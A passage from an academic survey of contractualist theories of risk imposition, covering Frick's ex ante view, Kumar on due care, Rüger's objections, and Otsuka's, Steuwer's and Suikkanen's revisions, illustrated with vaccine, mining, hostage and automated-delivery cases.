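James thinks contractualism allows officials to use cost-benefit analysis when the practice gives everyone better prospects and nobody has a reasonable complaint about the risks she is exposed to. He calls this good aggregation, and contrasts it with the bad aggregation of utilitarians, who don't set these conditions. Even when the conditions are met, not every result is justified. For example, workplaces may still have to become steadily safer if the improvements are affordable.

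Fried's point still holds where everyone has the same prospects. The original fast policy passes both tests, which differ only in why they allow it. Fried says she is looking for a different rule for making decisions, though she grants that a different explanation could matter. The explanation has some practical importance, because an official who knows why cost-benefit analysis is allowed also knows when to stop using it, as she should when she learns about the depot road.

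Cost-benefit analysis and the strongest-complaint rule disagree most when one group bears a risk and removing it would burden a much larger group. Suppose 100 farmers live under a flight path, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year of a 1,000-unit injury, and a precaution would remove the risk but impose a burden of 0.0005 units on each of ten million passengers. The total burden is 5,000 units and the total expected benefit is 0.1, so cost-benefit analysis rejects the precaution. But each farmer's complaint is 0.001, twice that of any passenger, so the strongest-complaint rule requires it. This result supports James's demand for more precaution on behalf of people who don't benefit from the risky activity. It also makes the demand look excessive, since the total burden is 50,000 times the expected harm prevented.

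Fried pressed an objection of this kind in *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* (2020). She accepts that the move to ex ante complaints removes the paradox of making an act's wrongness depend on its results, but argues that it brings equally serious problems and that the view works only in a small set of artificial cases. According to Peter Vallentyne's review of her 2020 book *Facing Up to Scarcity*, she thinks that giving priority to the worst-off person rules out acceptable trade-offs, such as giving a billion people a significant benefit at a very small sacrifice to that person.

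As stated, this example doesn't count against the strongest-complaint rule, which compares what people would lose, because each of the billion would lose more than the worst-off person. It would count against a rule that always favoured whoever had the worst prospects. But the objection does work against the strongest-complaint rule if each of the billion gains slightly less than the worst-off person gives up, as with the flight path. James leaves open whether claims might be overridden when honouring them would burden others too much in total. That would avoid the extreme result, but he would then need to say how much is too much, and what is permissible would depend partly on the total burden, when contractualists wanted it to depend on individual complaints.

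Some legal standards also demand more than cost-benefit analysis does, and they don't depend on unequal risks. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), Fried calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for deciding how careful people must be when they do something useful but risky. The legal scholar Gregory Keating disagrees. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), he points to two other standards in American law. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires pesticide residues to be safe, which it defines as a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", and regulators who apply this standard don't consider the cost. Other laws require an industry to reduce significant risks as far as is feasible, which means as far as it can without endangering its long-term health.

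One of Fried's examples shows how the feasibility standard can differ from cost-benefit analysis. A city wants to build a stadium that will give spectators $10 million worth of enjoyment a year. If it spends $1 million on protecting passers-by during construction, it can expect four deaths. Spending $10 million reduces this to two, and spending $50 billion reduces it to one. If we value a life at $5 million, Keating's illustrative figure, cost-benefit analysis favors spending $10 million, because the extra $9 million saves two lives worth $10 million. The feasibility standard would also stop there, since no stadium could cover a $50 billion safety bill. But suppose the city could reduce the expected deaths from 2 to 1.5 by spending another $10 million. Cost-benefit analysis would not justify this, because half a life is worth only $2.5 million, but the feasibility standard would require it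 if the risk was significant and the stadium could still cover its costs.

Keating defends these standards for reasons a contractualist could accept. He thinks principles about risk must be justifiable both to potential victims and to those who benefit, and that serious injury is especially bad because it takes away basic abilities, a loss that few benefits could make up for. His position still differs from James's in the delivery example. If regulators counted a one-in-a-million risk as significant, the feasibility standard would require the safety check, because the couriers could run the check and stay in business. On James's view, a resident who expects to gain 4.999 units from skipping the check has no grounds for complaint.

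## 2015: Frick and Kumar on risks that serve each person's interest

James defended the ex ante view by arguing that people can act only on what they are in a position to know. That explains why a careful driver does nothing wrong, but it gives the person he hits little reason to accept the principle he was following. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), finds such a reason in her own interests. Many risky policies give everyone they endanger better prospects than any safer policy would. We can then tell each person, including anyone who is later harmed, that we chose what was best for her given what we knew at the time.

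### Mass Vaccination

Frick's main example concerns a virus that will kill one million young children unless they get a vaccine. Only one kind can be produced, and every child will receive it. Frick discusses three vaccines across two versions of the case, and Rüger presents them together. With the paralysing vaccine, every child survives, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying, independently of what happens to the others. The selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain not to protect the other 1,000, and doctors already know from their genes which children these are.

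Rüger puts the value of a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. On these figures, the children have the following prospects:

| | Each of the 1,000 children with the gene | Each of the other 999,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysing vaccine | 8 | 8 |
| Risky vaccine | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Selective vaccine | 0 | 10 |

The choice between the paralysing vaccine and the selective one involves no uncertainty, so all contractualists should agree about it. A child with the gene loses 8 units if we choose the selective vaccine, and each of the others loses 2 if we choose the paralysing one, so the strongest-complaint rule favours the paralysing vaccine. The risky vaccine leaves every child 1.99 units better off in expectation than the paralysing one, so nobody has an overall complaint against it. It also beats the selective vaccine, because a child with the gene would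 lose 9.99 units under the selective vaccine, while each of the others would lose only 0.01 under the risky one. Frick therefore ranks the risky vaccine first and the selective one last.

An ex post contractualist, by contrast, favours the paralysing vaccine. The risky vaccine will probably fail to protect about 1,000 children, and the chance that it protects every child is less than 1 in 10^400. Since some child is practically certain to die, an ex post contractualist counts that child's death in full. Rüger thinks an ex post contractualist would probably be indifferent between the other two vaccines, because about 1,000 children die either way.

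Frick thinks this overlooks a difference between the "luckless" children who die under the risky vaccine and the "doomed" children who die under the selective one. With the risky vaccine we know that someone will die, but with the selective one there is "someone whom we know will die". Before anyone gets the risky vaccine, we can honestly tell every child that it is her best chance. We could not say the same of the selective vaccine to a child whose genes guarantee that it won't work for her.

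The example also bears on Fried's dilemma, because it shows that Frick's view differs from cost-benefit analysis, at least when some people's prospects are much worse than others'. A utilitarian would agree with Frick that the risky vaccine is better than the paralysing one, as Fried would expect when everyone has the same prospects. But a utilitarian would rank the selective vaccine equal to the risky one, since both have an expected total of 9.99 million units, and therefore above the paralysing one. Frick ranks the selective vaccine last because of what it does to 1,000 particular children.

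How many deaths the argument permits depends on the figures for well-being. On Rüger's figures, the risky vaccine would remain in every child's interest until its chance of failure reached 20%, at which point about 200,000 children would die. Frick needs only the much more modest claim that escaping certain paralysis in one leg is worth a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Still, the argument doesn't limit the number of deaths as such, because only the odds facing each child matter, and those would be the same if there were a hundred million children.

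### One child at a time

Frick supports his ranking with what Rüger calls the argument from the single-person case. Suppose Clara is the only child at risk. Her prospects are worth 8 with the paralysing vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one, so anyone who cared only about Clara would give her the risky one. The same is true of every child in Mass Vaccination. We can therefore break the policy into a million choices, each about one child, and the risky vaccine is the right choice in all of them.

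Rüger takes this argument to commit Frick to the ex ante Pareto principle, that we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than every other option. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also relies on a Pareto principle, but Frick need not accept Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion. When no option is best for everyone, Frick goes back to comparing individual complaints, and the resulting choices need not satisfy Harsanyi's other assumptions.

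The single-person case also gives Frick a reply to Reibetanz, who held that we should count a victim's complaint in full once we know that there will be a victim. As Suikkanen explains, Frick thinks this relies on an "Argument from Certain Loss", according to which a victim's complaint is stronger because somebody was bound to suffer the harm. Frick thinks that if Clara chose the risky vaccine for herself and died, she would have no complaint about that choice. Yet on the ex post view, a child who runs the same risk in Mass Vaccination and dies does have a complaint, apparently because of what might have happened to other children. Frick suspects that the ex post view involves adding up complaints after all, from people who are harmed in different possible outcomes.

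Frick's argument also works if somebody else chooses for Clara, as in Rüger's version. If that person cared only about her and knew all that anyone could know, it is hard to see what Clara could reproach them with. This is a reply to the objection that Clara has no complaint simply because the choice was hers, whereas the children in Mass Vaccination and a pedestrian hit by a stranger's delivery van choose nothing.

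The suspicion about adding up complaints is less convincing. The children's risks are independent, so one child's death does not save another. An ex post contractualist can therefore say that the dead child's complaint is only about her own death. But whether we may give a child the vaccine that is best for her would still depend on how many other children are getting it, as with the town and the city region.

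Clara's best option also depends on what we know about her. By "probability" Frick means epistemic probability, which reflects our information and does not require chance in the world itself. A child's genes may already settle whether she will live, but her risk is still 1 in 1,000 as long as nobody can tell. Frick considers a case in which a very expensive test could identify the children whom a vaccine will fail. He would allow us to vaccinate without the test, because we can tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help her, given what we could learn at reasonable expense. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, reports that Frick discounts complaints if it would be impossible or too burdensome to identify the victim. Rüger and Steuwer deny that a complaint should depend on how hard it is to identify the victim.

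In the delivery example, removing the whole risk is worth 0.001 units a year to each resident, so giving up more than that for a better forecast of who will get hurt would not be in her interest. If the agents already log every near miss, they might be able to produce such a forecast while requiring her to give up far less.

### The decomposition test

The ex ante Pareto principle seems to allow some terrible plans, including the forced medical experiments that led Scanlon to reject the ex ante view. Suppose a country of ten million people picks ten of them by lottery each year for lethal experiments, and the research prevents 50 deaths from disease a year. The research lowers each person's annual risk of death by 5 in a million, and the lottery raises it by 1 in a million. The plan therefore reduces everyone's risk by 4 in a million, and anyone who cared only about one citizen would want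 the country to adopt it.

Frick answers with a decomposition test. If a plan consists of several voluntary actions at different times, it is acceptable only if each action is justifiable to everyone when somebody performs it. Holding the lottery may pass this test. But when the experimenters are about to begin, the person in front of them faces certain death, while everyone else stands to gain at most a 5-in-a-million reduction in risk. Her complaint is 200,000 times as strong as any of theirs, so the experimenters must stop. Suikkanen notes that Lenman and the philosopher Rahul Kumar give similar replies.

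Vaccinating a million children with the risky vaccine passes the same test. When a nurse gives a child the injection, it still offers that child her best prospects, and if it fails, no one has to kill her at a later step. The test explains how two plans with similar odds can differ morally without referring to anyone's aims, as Lenman's Aim Consistency Principle does.

The test conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle as stated, because it forbids the lottery even though the lottery gives everyone better prospects than having no lottery. Frick therefore has to restrict the principle to single decisions, or to plans whose every step is acceptable. People who follow the test will also sometimes all have worse prospects than people who could bind themselves to carry out the plan. In the example, the country forgoes a net saving of 40 lives a year.

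Fried asked why contractualists should prefer what a person would say once she is in danger to what she would have said beforehand. Frick can reply that he requires a justification at both times. Contractualists judge actions, and experimenting on someone is a separate action from setting up a lottery. The lottery was in the victim's interest beforehand, but she never agreed to it, and it is no longer in her interest when the experimenters begin. That seems a fair answer, though it would need more defence if she had willingly signed up in return for the benefits.

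The test is less helpful in Kamm's ambulance case, where the driver must brake for a pedestrian even though his five patients will die because of the delay. The pedestrian and each patient stand to lose their lives, so the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal. To explain why the driver must brake, Frick would need a further claim, such as that people have a stronger complaint against someone who kills them than against someone who fails to save them.

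Automation poses a further problem because the test, as Suikkanen states it, applies to voluntary actions, and a machine could hold the lottery and then perform the experiments without any further human decision. It would be absurd if that made the plan acceptable. Similarly, developers who programmed vans in January not to brake for pedestrians could hardly defend themselves by saying that nobody acted in November. The test could be extended to every point at which a system can still respond to new information, so that an agent would have to stop once its sensors detected somebody in its path. But the extended test would still not cover a van whose makers had removed its ability to brake, which resembles Kamm's case of the town that disables its ambulances' brakes.

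### Miners and choices that are competitive ex ante

In the choice between the risky and paralysing vaccines, all the children have the same interests. Frick calls a choice competitive ex ante if some people's prospects can improve only if others' worsen. In his example, Miners, Jones (Frick calls him Gareth) is trapped in a collapsed shaft and will die unless the company spends all its available money on a rescue. The company could instead make the mine safer for the 100 other workers, which would reduce each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% and be expected to save two lives.

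Frick argues that the company should rescue Jones. If it had to choose between saving one person from certain death and reducing one other person's risk of death from 3% to 1%, it should clearly save the first. Each of the 100 workers likewise stands to gain a 2-percentage-point reduction in risk, so Jones's complaint is about 50 times as strong as any worker's, and the workers may not add theirs together. Frick presents this as a principled reason to prioritize people we can identify over people we know only as statistics.

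As Rüger points out, ex ante contractualism favours Jones because his claim is stronger, and knowing who he is matters only because it means we needn't discount his claim. If we knew the name of a worker with a 2% risk, that would not by itself give her any priority.

Frick also argues that ex post contractualists get Miners wrong. He thinks their view implies that the company should let Jones die, because his death and the deaths of two future workers ground equally strong complaints, and two is more than one. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists needn't treat two expected deaths as certain. They can take into account that the improvements have only about a 60% chance of saving at least two people. Rüger also denies that counting the workers' risks together is objectionable aggregation, because together those risks may amount to a death that a particular worker suffers, whereas nobody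 suffers the sum of many people's headaches.

The ex ante view is harder to defend when the mine is larger. The improvements would be expected to save 20 lives with 1,000 other workers, and 20,000 with a million, the figure Suikkanen uses. But each worker's complaint is still based on a 2-percentage-point difference in risk, so the strongest-complaint rule still favours Jones. Frick admits that this "goes too far". He accepts that at some number of expected deaths, which he leaves open, the company should let Jones die.

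Frick concludes that contractualism must be supplemented with other moral principles, such as one that gives weight to people's well-being in general. The company may owe it to Jones to rescue him and yet be right, all things considered, to prevent a much greater loss of life instead. Scanlon had already limited contractualism to the part of morality that concerns what people owe to each other. Frick goes further because he thinks other principles can override contractualism even on how we should treat one another.

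Rüger finds this ad hoc. He thinks that if contractualists can turn to another principle whenever their own gives the wrong answer, their theory becomes hard to test and loses much of its value. He adds that ex post contractualists could do the same. They could say that we should in principle choose the paralysing vaccine, but that leaving a million children with a paralysed leg is so bad overall that we should choose the risky one.

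However, the two sides would need to appeal to total well-being in different cases. An option that is best for every person in advance also has the highest expected total well-being, so concern for the total will never overturn the ex ante verdict in a case like Mass Vaccination, or on any other risk that everyone has reason to accept. An ex post contractualist would need to appeal to the total to justify almost every form of travel and medicine. Frick's pluralism therefore weakens his theory less than it would weaken ex post contractualism, though he still has to explain how many expected deaths it takes to outweigh what the company owes to Jones.

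Scanlon's 2025 revision suggests a way to stay within contractualism. On that view, Jones would have to consider all the workers' reasons together before rejecting a principle that favoured the safety improvements. This may or may not help, because Scanlon leaves open whether a 2% risk of death is relevant to somebody else's certain death.

### Kumar on due care

Frick's examples have a fixed list of options, but people who take risks usually also decide how careful to be. Kumar's *Risking and Wronging* makes the permission to take a risk depend on due care. Even if an activity is in everyone's interest, people may not carry it out carelessly. If they take the care they owe to others and somebody still gets hurt, they have not wronged that person.

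Kumar makes a similar point about responsibility in another essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He holds that a person must bear a burden herself if nobody owed it to her to do more to help her avoid it. In an example from Scanlon, a city has to remove hazardous waste from near a residential area. Even with reasonable precautions, some of the chemicals will escape and damage the lungs of anyone who goes near the site. If the officials put up barriers and warn everybody to stay indoors, they have not wronged a resident who climbs over the barriers out of curiosity.

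A variant of the case shows that due care requires more than keeping injuries low. Suppose that warnings would attract so many curious people that more people would get hurt than if the officials removed the waste in secret. Kumar thinks the officials should still issue the warnings. People have reason to want control over the risks they run, and to object if officials hide information because they don't trust the public to use it sensibly.

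This is a problem for the ex ante Pareto principle if we measure people's prospects only by their chances of injury, because a typical resident may then be better off with the secret removal. To agree with Kumar, we have to count control and honest treatment among the resident's interests, or accept them as separate grounds for complaint. The same would apply if delivery agents could reduce injuries slightly by secretly altering the walking directions on people's phones. On Kumar's reasoning, the developers should publish the vans' routes and let pedestrians decide for themselves, even if a few more of them got hurt.

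Due care also limits the delivery agents when they have more than two policies to choose from. Suppose that a cheap sensor would halve the number of injuries but slow deliveries a little, at a burden of 0.0002 units a year to each resident. With the sensor, a resident expects to gain 5 − 0.0002 − 0.0005, or 4.9993 units, compared with 4.999 under the original fast policy. Everyone has better prospects with the sensor, so the agents must use it. In general, the ex ante view requires any precaution whose burden to each person is smaller than the expected harm it saves her. In this example, the required burden can never be more than 0.001 units a year, and cost-benefit analysis would set the same limit.

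To apply this standard, we need to know how large a person's risk is. Suikkanen follows Kumar in treating risk as the frequency with which people in a given position suffer the harm, so its size depends on how we describe the position. A resident of the city region has a one-in-a-million risk, but a resident who cycles to a night shift past the depot might have a much higher one. With gains of 5 units and injuries of 1,000, the members of a group are worse off under the fast policy if their annual risk is above 1 in 200. Since there are only about ten injuries a year, no such group can have more than about 2,000 members, or 0.02% of the population. Regional averages would not reveal a group that small, so due care would plausibly require the agents to search their records for one.

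Contractualists can also apply these ideas to people who cannot yet look after themselves. Kumar (2018) argues in *Risking Future Generations* that when a policy puts future generations' interests at risk, the objection is often that it wrongs the people who will be alive then.

### Scanlon's change of mind

By the time Frick's article appeared, Scanlon had given up the ex post view. In his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he discusses an objection by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve to his account of responsibility, and argues that the difficulty lies in how contractualism takes account of risk. According to Rüger, Scanlon credited his change of position to an earlier version of Frick's article.

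Suikkanen says that Scanlon now endorses the ex ante view, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says only that he and most other contractualists now favour either that view or a combination of it and the ex post view. On either account, Scanlon no longer holds that the strength of a complaint is independent of how likely the harm was. Frick's decomposition test removes his main reason for holding this, because it lets ex ante contractualists condemn the forced experiments too.

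### The fast policy when everyone has an agent

The fast policy resembles the risky vaccine if every resident has a delivery agent. Each resident gains 5 units a year against an expected loss of only 0.001, so the policy improves everyone's prospects. Someone who cared about only one resident, whoever that was, would therefore choose the fast policy for the whole region. The ex ante Pareto principle implies that the people who actually decide should choose it too.

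This justification appeals to each person's own prospects, not to the agents' loyalty to their principals. If a stranger's van hits a pedestrian, the fact that the stranger got his parcel sooner would hardly justify the policy to her. But we can tell her that the fast policy gave her better prospects than the checked one, because she had an agent too and nobody could have known that she would be hit. We could not say this to someone without an agent, who runs the same risk but gets none of the gains.

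The policy also passes the decomposition test if the agents respond to what they learn on the road. An unchecked dispatch adds only a minute risk for anyone. If a van's sensors then detect a pedestrian in its path, the van must stop, because a serious injury to her would outweigh a short delay for the person waiting for the delivery.

The ex ante and ex post views still disagree when we consider whole lives. Over 80 years, a resident gains 400 units from faster deliveries and has about an 80-in-a-million chance of injury, so her prospects are still excellent. But a resident who is injured loses 1,000 units and ends up about 600 worse off than if the agents had always run the check, so on the ex post view she can still reject the policy.

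The ex ante view would permit far more than ten injuries a year. The fast policy is in each resident's interest as long as her annual risk of injury is below 0.5%. At 0.49%, the vans would injure about 49,000 people a year, and roughly a third of residents would be hurt at least once in 80 years. Nobody would have an ex ante complaint, because everyone would still have slightly better prospects than under the checked policy. The principle Frick adds to deal with large mines could not rule this out either, because the total gain of 50 million units a year would still exceed the expected loss of 49 million.

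## 2015 to 2021: unidentified victims and the revised theories

Frick's argument depends on what we know about the people at risk. He ranks the selective vaccine last because doctors already know which 1,000 children it will fail. Rüger asks how Frick should judge a vaccine that is certain to fail 1,000 children whom nobody can identify. In Rüger's example, doctors have tested every child for the relevant gene and found exactly 1,000 carriers, but a computer failure prevents them from matching the results to the children.

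As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 1-in-1,000 chance of carrying the gene. Her prospects are therefore worth 9.99, the same as with the risky vaccine and better than the 8 she would get from the paralysing one. So the ex ante view permits this vaccine, although it would forbid the same vaccine if the computer had kept working. Rüger finds this implausible because the same children die either way.

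Rüger adds a second vaccine that would fail a different group of 1,000 unknown children. The two vaccines are equally good, so we pick one at random. Technicians then recover the records for that vaccine, and we learn which children it will fail. Rüger thinks switching now would be arbitrary, since it would only hold a second lottery at other children's expense. But the ex ante view requires the switch, because the identified children now face certain death and switching would expose everyone else to only a tiny risk. An ex ante contractualist might accept the switch and say that the identified children are owed the chance to survive. The total number of deaths would be the same, so switching is perhaps less absurd than Rüger suggests.

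### The glass boxes

Rüger's main example is harder to accept. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must choose whether he shoots at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently disfigure the people inside. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. A life in full health is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0.

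If you can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should spare her, because she would lose 10 units of well-being and each of the others would lose only 0.5. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Each hostage then has a 1-in-26 chance of being there. If the villain shoots at the last box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Shooting at the last box gives every hostage better prospects, so on the ex ante view, you should let the villain kill whoever is inside.

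This result depends on the number of hostages. With *n* people in the thicker boxes, shooting at the last box is better for everyone in advance when 0.5*n* is greater than 10, so when *n* is above 20. A utilitarian would switch to the last box at the same number. Yet adding hostages makes nobody's injury worse, and Rüger thinks contractualists should not let one person die to spare others a fairly minor harm, however many others there are. Frick's pluralism doesn't solve this problem, because concern for total well-being also favours shooting at the last box.

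Frick calls this reasoning "counting the numbers without aggregating", and an ex ante contractualist can accept the result. If you could consult the hostages, they would all ask you to choose the last box, and so would a guardian who cared about only one of them. You can therefore offer the person who dies the same justification that Frick offers a child who dies after getting the risky vaccine.

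But you also know that you would spare the person in the last box if you learned her name, whoever she is, which weakens this justification. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that when we can already tell what we would decide with full information, we should make that decision. Here you can tell, because you would spare the last box whichever name you learned.

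A further difficulty arises if you can look inside the boxes at no cost. If you look, the ex ante view requires you to spare the person in the last box, which leaves each hostage with prospects of 9.52. If you don't look, you may choose the last box, and each hostage's prospects are 9.62. Every hostage therefore has reason to want you not to look. James, who counts what people could reasonably have found out, might reply that you cannot weaken someone's complaint by choosing not to look. But he would then have to explain why the hostages' shared interest in your ignorance isn't decisive.

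The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested a different reply to Rüger. According to this reply, somebody is already in the last box, so it isn't really true that each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being there, or that shooting at it is in everyone's interest. Rüger answers that Frick can't say this, because there is also a fact about which children carry the gene, and Frick would let us give the children the vaccine if finding out were too expensive.

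Someone who distinguishes epistemic from objective probability can make the reply. Epistemic probability is how confident we should be, given our information, while objective probability is chance in the world. Steuwer illustrates the difference with a coin. Before you toss it, the objective probability that it will land heads is one half. Once it has landed and you have covered it with your hand, you should still be 50% confident that it is heads, but the result is settled. Steuwer bases his theory on this difference, but Frick and Rüger both think it has no moral importance, and Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist.

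### Weighing a complaint by the chance that someone will have it

Rüger concludes that contractualists should care about the probability that someone will be harmed, rather than the probability that a particular person will be. He cites similar accounts by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Joe Horton, including Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017). On this approach, we discount a victim's complaint only if there may be no victim.

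Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, presents a sequence of cases that Steuwer later extends. In all of them, a government can prevent a catastrophe in one of two ways. One will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, a leg. The other puts 40 million Californians at risk of death, in a way that varies from case to case:

| Case | What happens in California |
|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition, whom nobody can identify |
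| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel, whose result nothing settles in advance, drops a ball that kills exactly one resident |
| Guns | A separate gun points at each resident and has a 1-in-40-million chance of firing, independently of the others |

In Dust and Wheel, each Californian has a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, and Frick would treat a complaint about that risk as trivial next to Bob's complaint about losing his leg. Otsuka thinks the government should nevertheless sacrifice Bob's leg in both cases, because somebody in California is certain to die otherwise.

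Guns is harder for an ex post contractualist because everyone might survive. There is about a 63% chance of at least one death, a 26% chance of at least two and an 8% chance of at least three. Reibetanz's version of the ex post view counts the victim's complaint in full only if it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on tiny possibilities. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two people is harmed, the slight chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms neither is enough to stop the victim's complaint from counting in full.

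He suggests ranking people by how badly they fare in each possible outcome and discounting the complaint attached to each place. In Guns, "the worst-off Californian" is a different person in different outcomes, but there is a 63% chance that whoever has this place will die. Her complaint is therefore 63% as strong as a complaint against certain death, but plausibly still stronger than Bob's.

In the delivery example, this method still forbids the fast policy in the city region, because the injured resident's complaint of 995 units is 99.995% likely to arise and the complaint against the safety check is only 5. In a town of 10,000, the chance of an injury is about 1%, which reduces the complaint to about 10, so the agents must still run the check. They may skip it only in places with fewer than about 5,000 people. Air travel, major building works and higher speed limits would remain forbidden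 wherever they offer only moderate benefits and affect enough people to make a death likely. A village could have a fireworks display, because it probably won't injure anyone seriously.

Steuwer finds this dependence on population absurd. In his example, a pollutant in the groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that has a 1-in-40-million chance of killing each resident. If the state releases it, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die, so the ex post view forbids the release. But Santa Barbara County has only 450,000 residents, so the chance that anyone there dies is just over 1%, and the county may release it. Other counties could do the same until the chemical had reached everybody. Each person would face the same risk as under a statewide release, but on the ex post view only the statewide release would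 wrong anyone. An ex post contractualist could require the counties to consider their combined risk, but would then need a rule for which decisions to combine.

He also argues that the method conflicts with another principle that ex post contractualists should want. A death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too, so two policies with the same expected number of deaths should be equally hard to justify. In Steuwer's case Gas, there is a 1-in-40-million chance that a gas kills everyone in California, and otherwise it harms nobody. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Wheel and Guns. But even the worst-off Californian has only a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, so under the method her complaint is trivial and the government may release the gas.

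To forbid Gas, an ex post contractualist would have to add together 40 million trivial complaints. Contractualists refuse to add up such complaints in Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. We can rescue Jones only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that millions are watching. Steuwer considers allowing small risks of death to add up when small disappointments do not, but points out that ex ante contractualists could then add up small risks in Wheel too, so there would be less reason to adopt the ex post view.

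Gas resembles the case in which all the delivery agents share one software fault. In the shared-fault case, the worst-off resident's discounted complaint is only about 0.001 units. Developers could therefore satisfy the ex post view by replacing many separate faults with a single shared one, even though most people would consider the shared fault at least as dangerous.

### Counting the harm together with the risk

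The philosopher Sune Holm defended the ex post view in 2018 against Frick's distinction between luckless and doomed children. He separates whether an action is wrong from whether we should decide to do it. An action that kills somebody may be wrong because of that death, and knowing that somebody will die is then a reason to decide against it. On this account, a luckless child can have a full complaint about her death, just as a doomed child can. Holm also questions whether Frick may assume that Clara would have no complaint if the risky vaccine killed her, since the two sides disagree about that.

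Holm answers the objection about ordinary life by arguing that many risky activities, like ambulances, also save lives or prevent other serious burdens, and Suikkanen adopts this answer. A ban on flying, for example, would stop organ deliveries and disaster relief. The answer helps with activities whose benefits are hard to separate. It doesn't help with tourist flights if airlines could keep flying organs and relief supplies without them, and the fast policy would be forbidden if the agents could instead skip the check only for urgent medicines.

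Suikkanen's own, more ambitious repair lets people complain both about the harm they suffer and about the risks they have lived under. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain about the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and about both the danger and being shot if it does. Contractualists allow these complaints to be combined because they belong to the same person. The resulting view is ex post, since it counts each harm in full, but it also makes it easier to justify a policy that keeps everyone's risks low.

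This changes the choice between the risky and the paralysing vaccines. A child who dies under the risky vaccine can complain about her death and the small risk of it. A child who is paralysed can complain about the paralysis and the certainty of getting it, which Suikkanen treats as a very serious risk. If risks carry enough weight, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint overall, and we should choose the risky vaccine, as Frick says.

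Suikkanen does not say how much weight complaints about risk should have. Suppose, for illustration, that such a complaint is *w* times the expected loss. On Rüger's figures, the paralysed child's complaint is 2 + 2*w*. The child who dies loses 8 units compared with the paralysing vaccine and has run a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing 10, so her complaint is 8 + 0.01*w*. Her complaint is weaker than the paralysed child's if *w* is above about 3.

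The fast policy is permissible only if *w* is far larger, above about 198. This is because a resident who forgoes 5 units under the checked policy has a complaint of 5 + 5*w*, while an injured resident has one of 995 + 0.001*w*. Someone who thought risks mattered ten times as much as expected losses could accept the vaccine but would have to forbid unchecked deliveries, along with most driving and flying for convenience.

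Suikkanen sees this flexibility as an advantage because some version of his view will support the right principles about risk, whatever they turn out to be. But we can't use the view to decide which risks to accept until we have settled how much weight to give them, and we would presumably settle that by looking at the same examples. Rüger's complaint that Frick's pluralism leaves too much open applies at least as strongly here. The view also counts a sure loss twice, once as a harm and again as a risk, and it is unclear why someone who is sure to lose 5 units should have a complaint about the danger of losing them.

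The forced medical experiments raise a further difficulty because, with the figures used earlier, they offer everyone the same gains and odds as the fast policy. Any value of *w* high enough to permit that policy would therefore permit the experiments too. Suikkanen avoids this by adding the victims' complaint that the experimenters have violated their autonomy. This addition is reasonable, but ex ante contractualists can make it too.

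Suikkanen claims a clearer advantage over Frick in Miners. He gives the trapped man an extra complaint because the man can no longer rely on other people's assurances of help, and this is enough to justify rescuing him when the mine has 100 other workers. With a million other workers, Suikkanen would improve safety instead, because a general principle of making such costly rescues would expose everyone to a serious risk. However, the improvements reduce each worker's risk by 2 percentage points in both mines. Having more workers raises the expected number of deaths but not the danger to any one of them, so Suikkanen needs a reason to think that a principle covering large mines would endanger each person more often.

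### Complaints that only real chance can weaken

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but bases it on objective probability. On this objective ex ante view, we discount a person's complaint only if there is a real chance that she will escape the harm. If her fate is already settled, her complaint has its full strength, even if no one can identify her.

In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does. The dust is certain to kill that person, so her complaint outweighs Bob's and the government should sacrifice his leg. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" does not yet refer to anyone in particular. Every actual Californian has a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, so Steuwer would let the government spin the wheel and spare Bob's leg. He would say the same about Guns and Gas.

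Steuwer's view avoids Rüger's result in the opaque boxes. Somebody is already in the last box, and "the person in the last box" identifies her as well as her name would, so you should spare her. The view also explains why a computer failure makes no difference in the case of the vaccine that fails 1,000 children with a certain gene. But suppose the villain assigns the hostages to boxes by an automatic random process after you have made your choice. Each hostage then has a real 25-in-26 chance of escaping unharmed if you choose the last box, and Steuwer's view permits that choice. Rüger's original objection applies again, because whether someone dies depends on the number of people with minor injuries.

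Steuwer's main argument is about the people we owe a justification to. He imagines the president explaining the decision to the person who will die. She could address "Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara" or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", and either way her words would be meant for exactly one person. Frick treats the two speeches differently because only the first identifies the victim. Steuwer thinks this confuses being able to justify an action to someone with being able to find and talk to them, and that the victim's name adds nothing morally important to what we already know about her situation.

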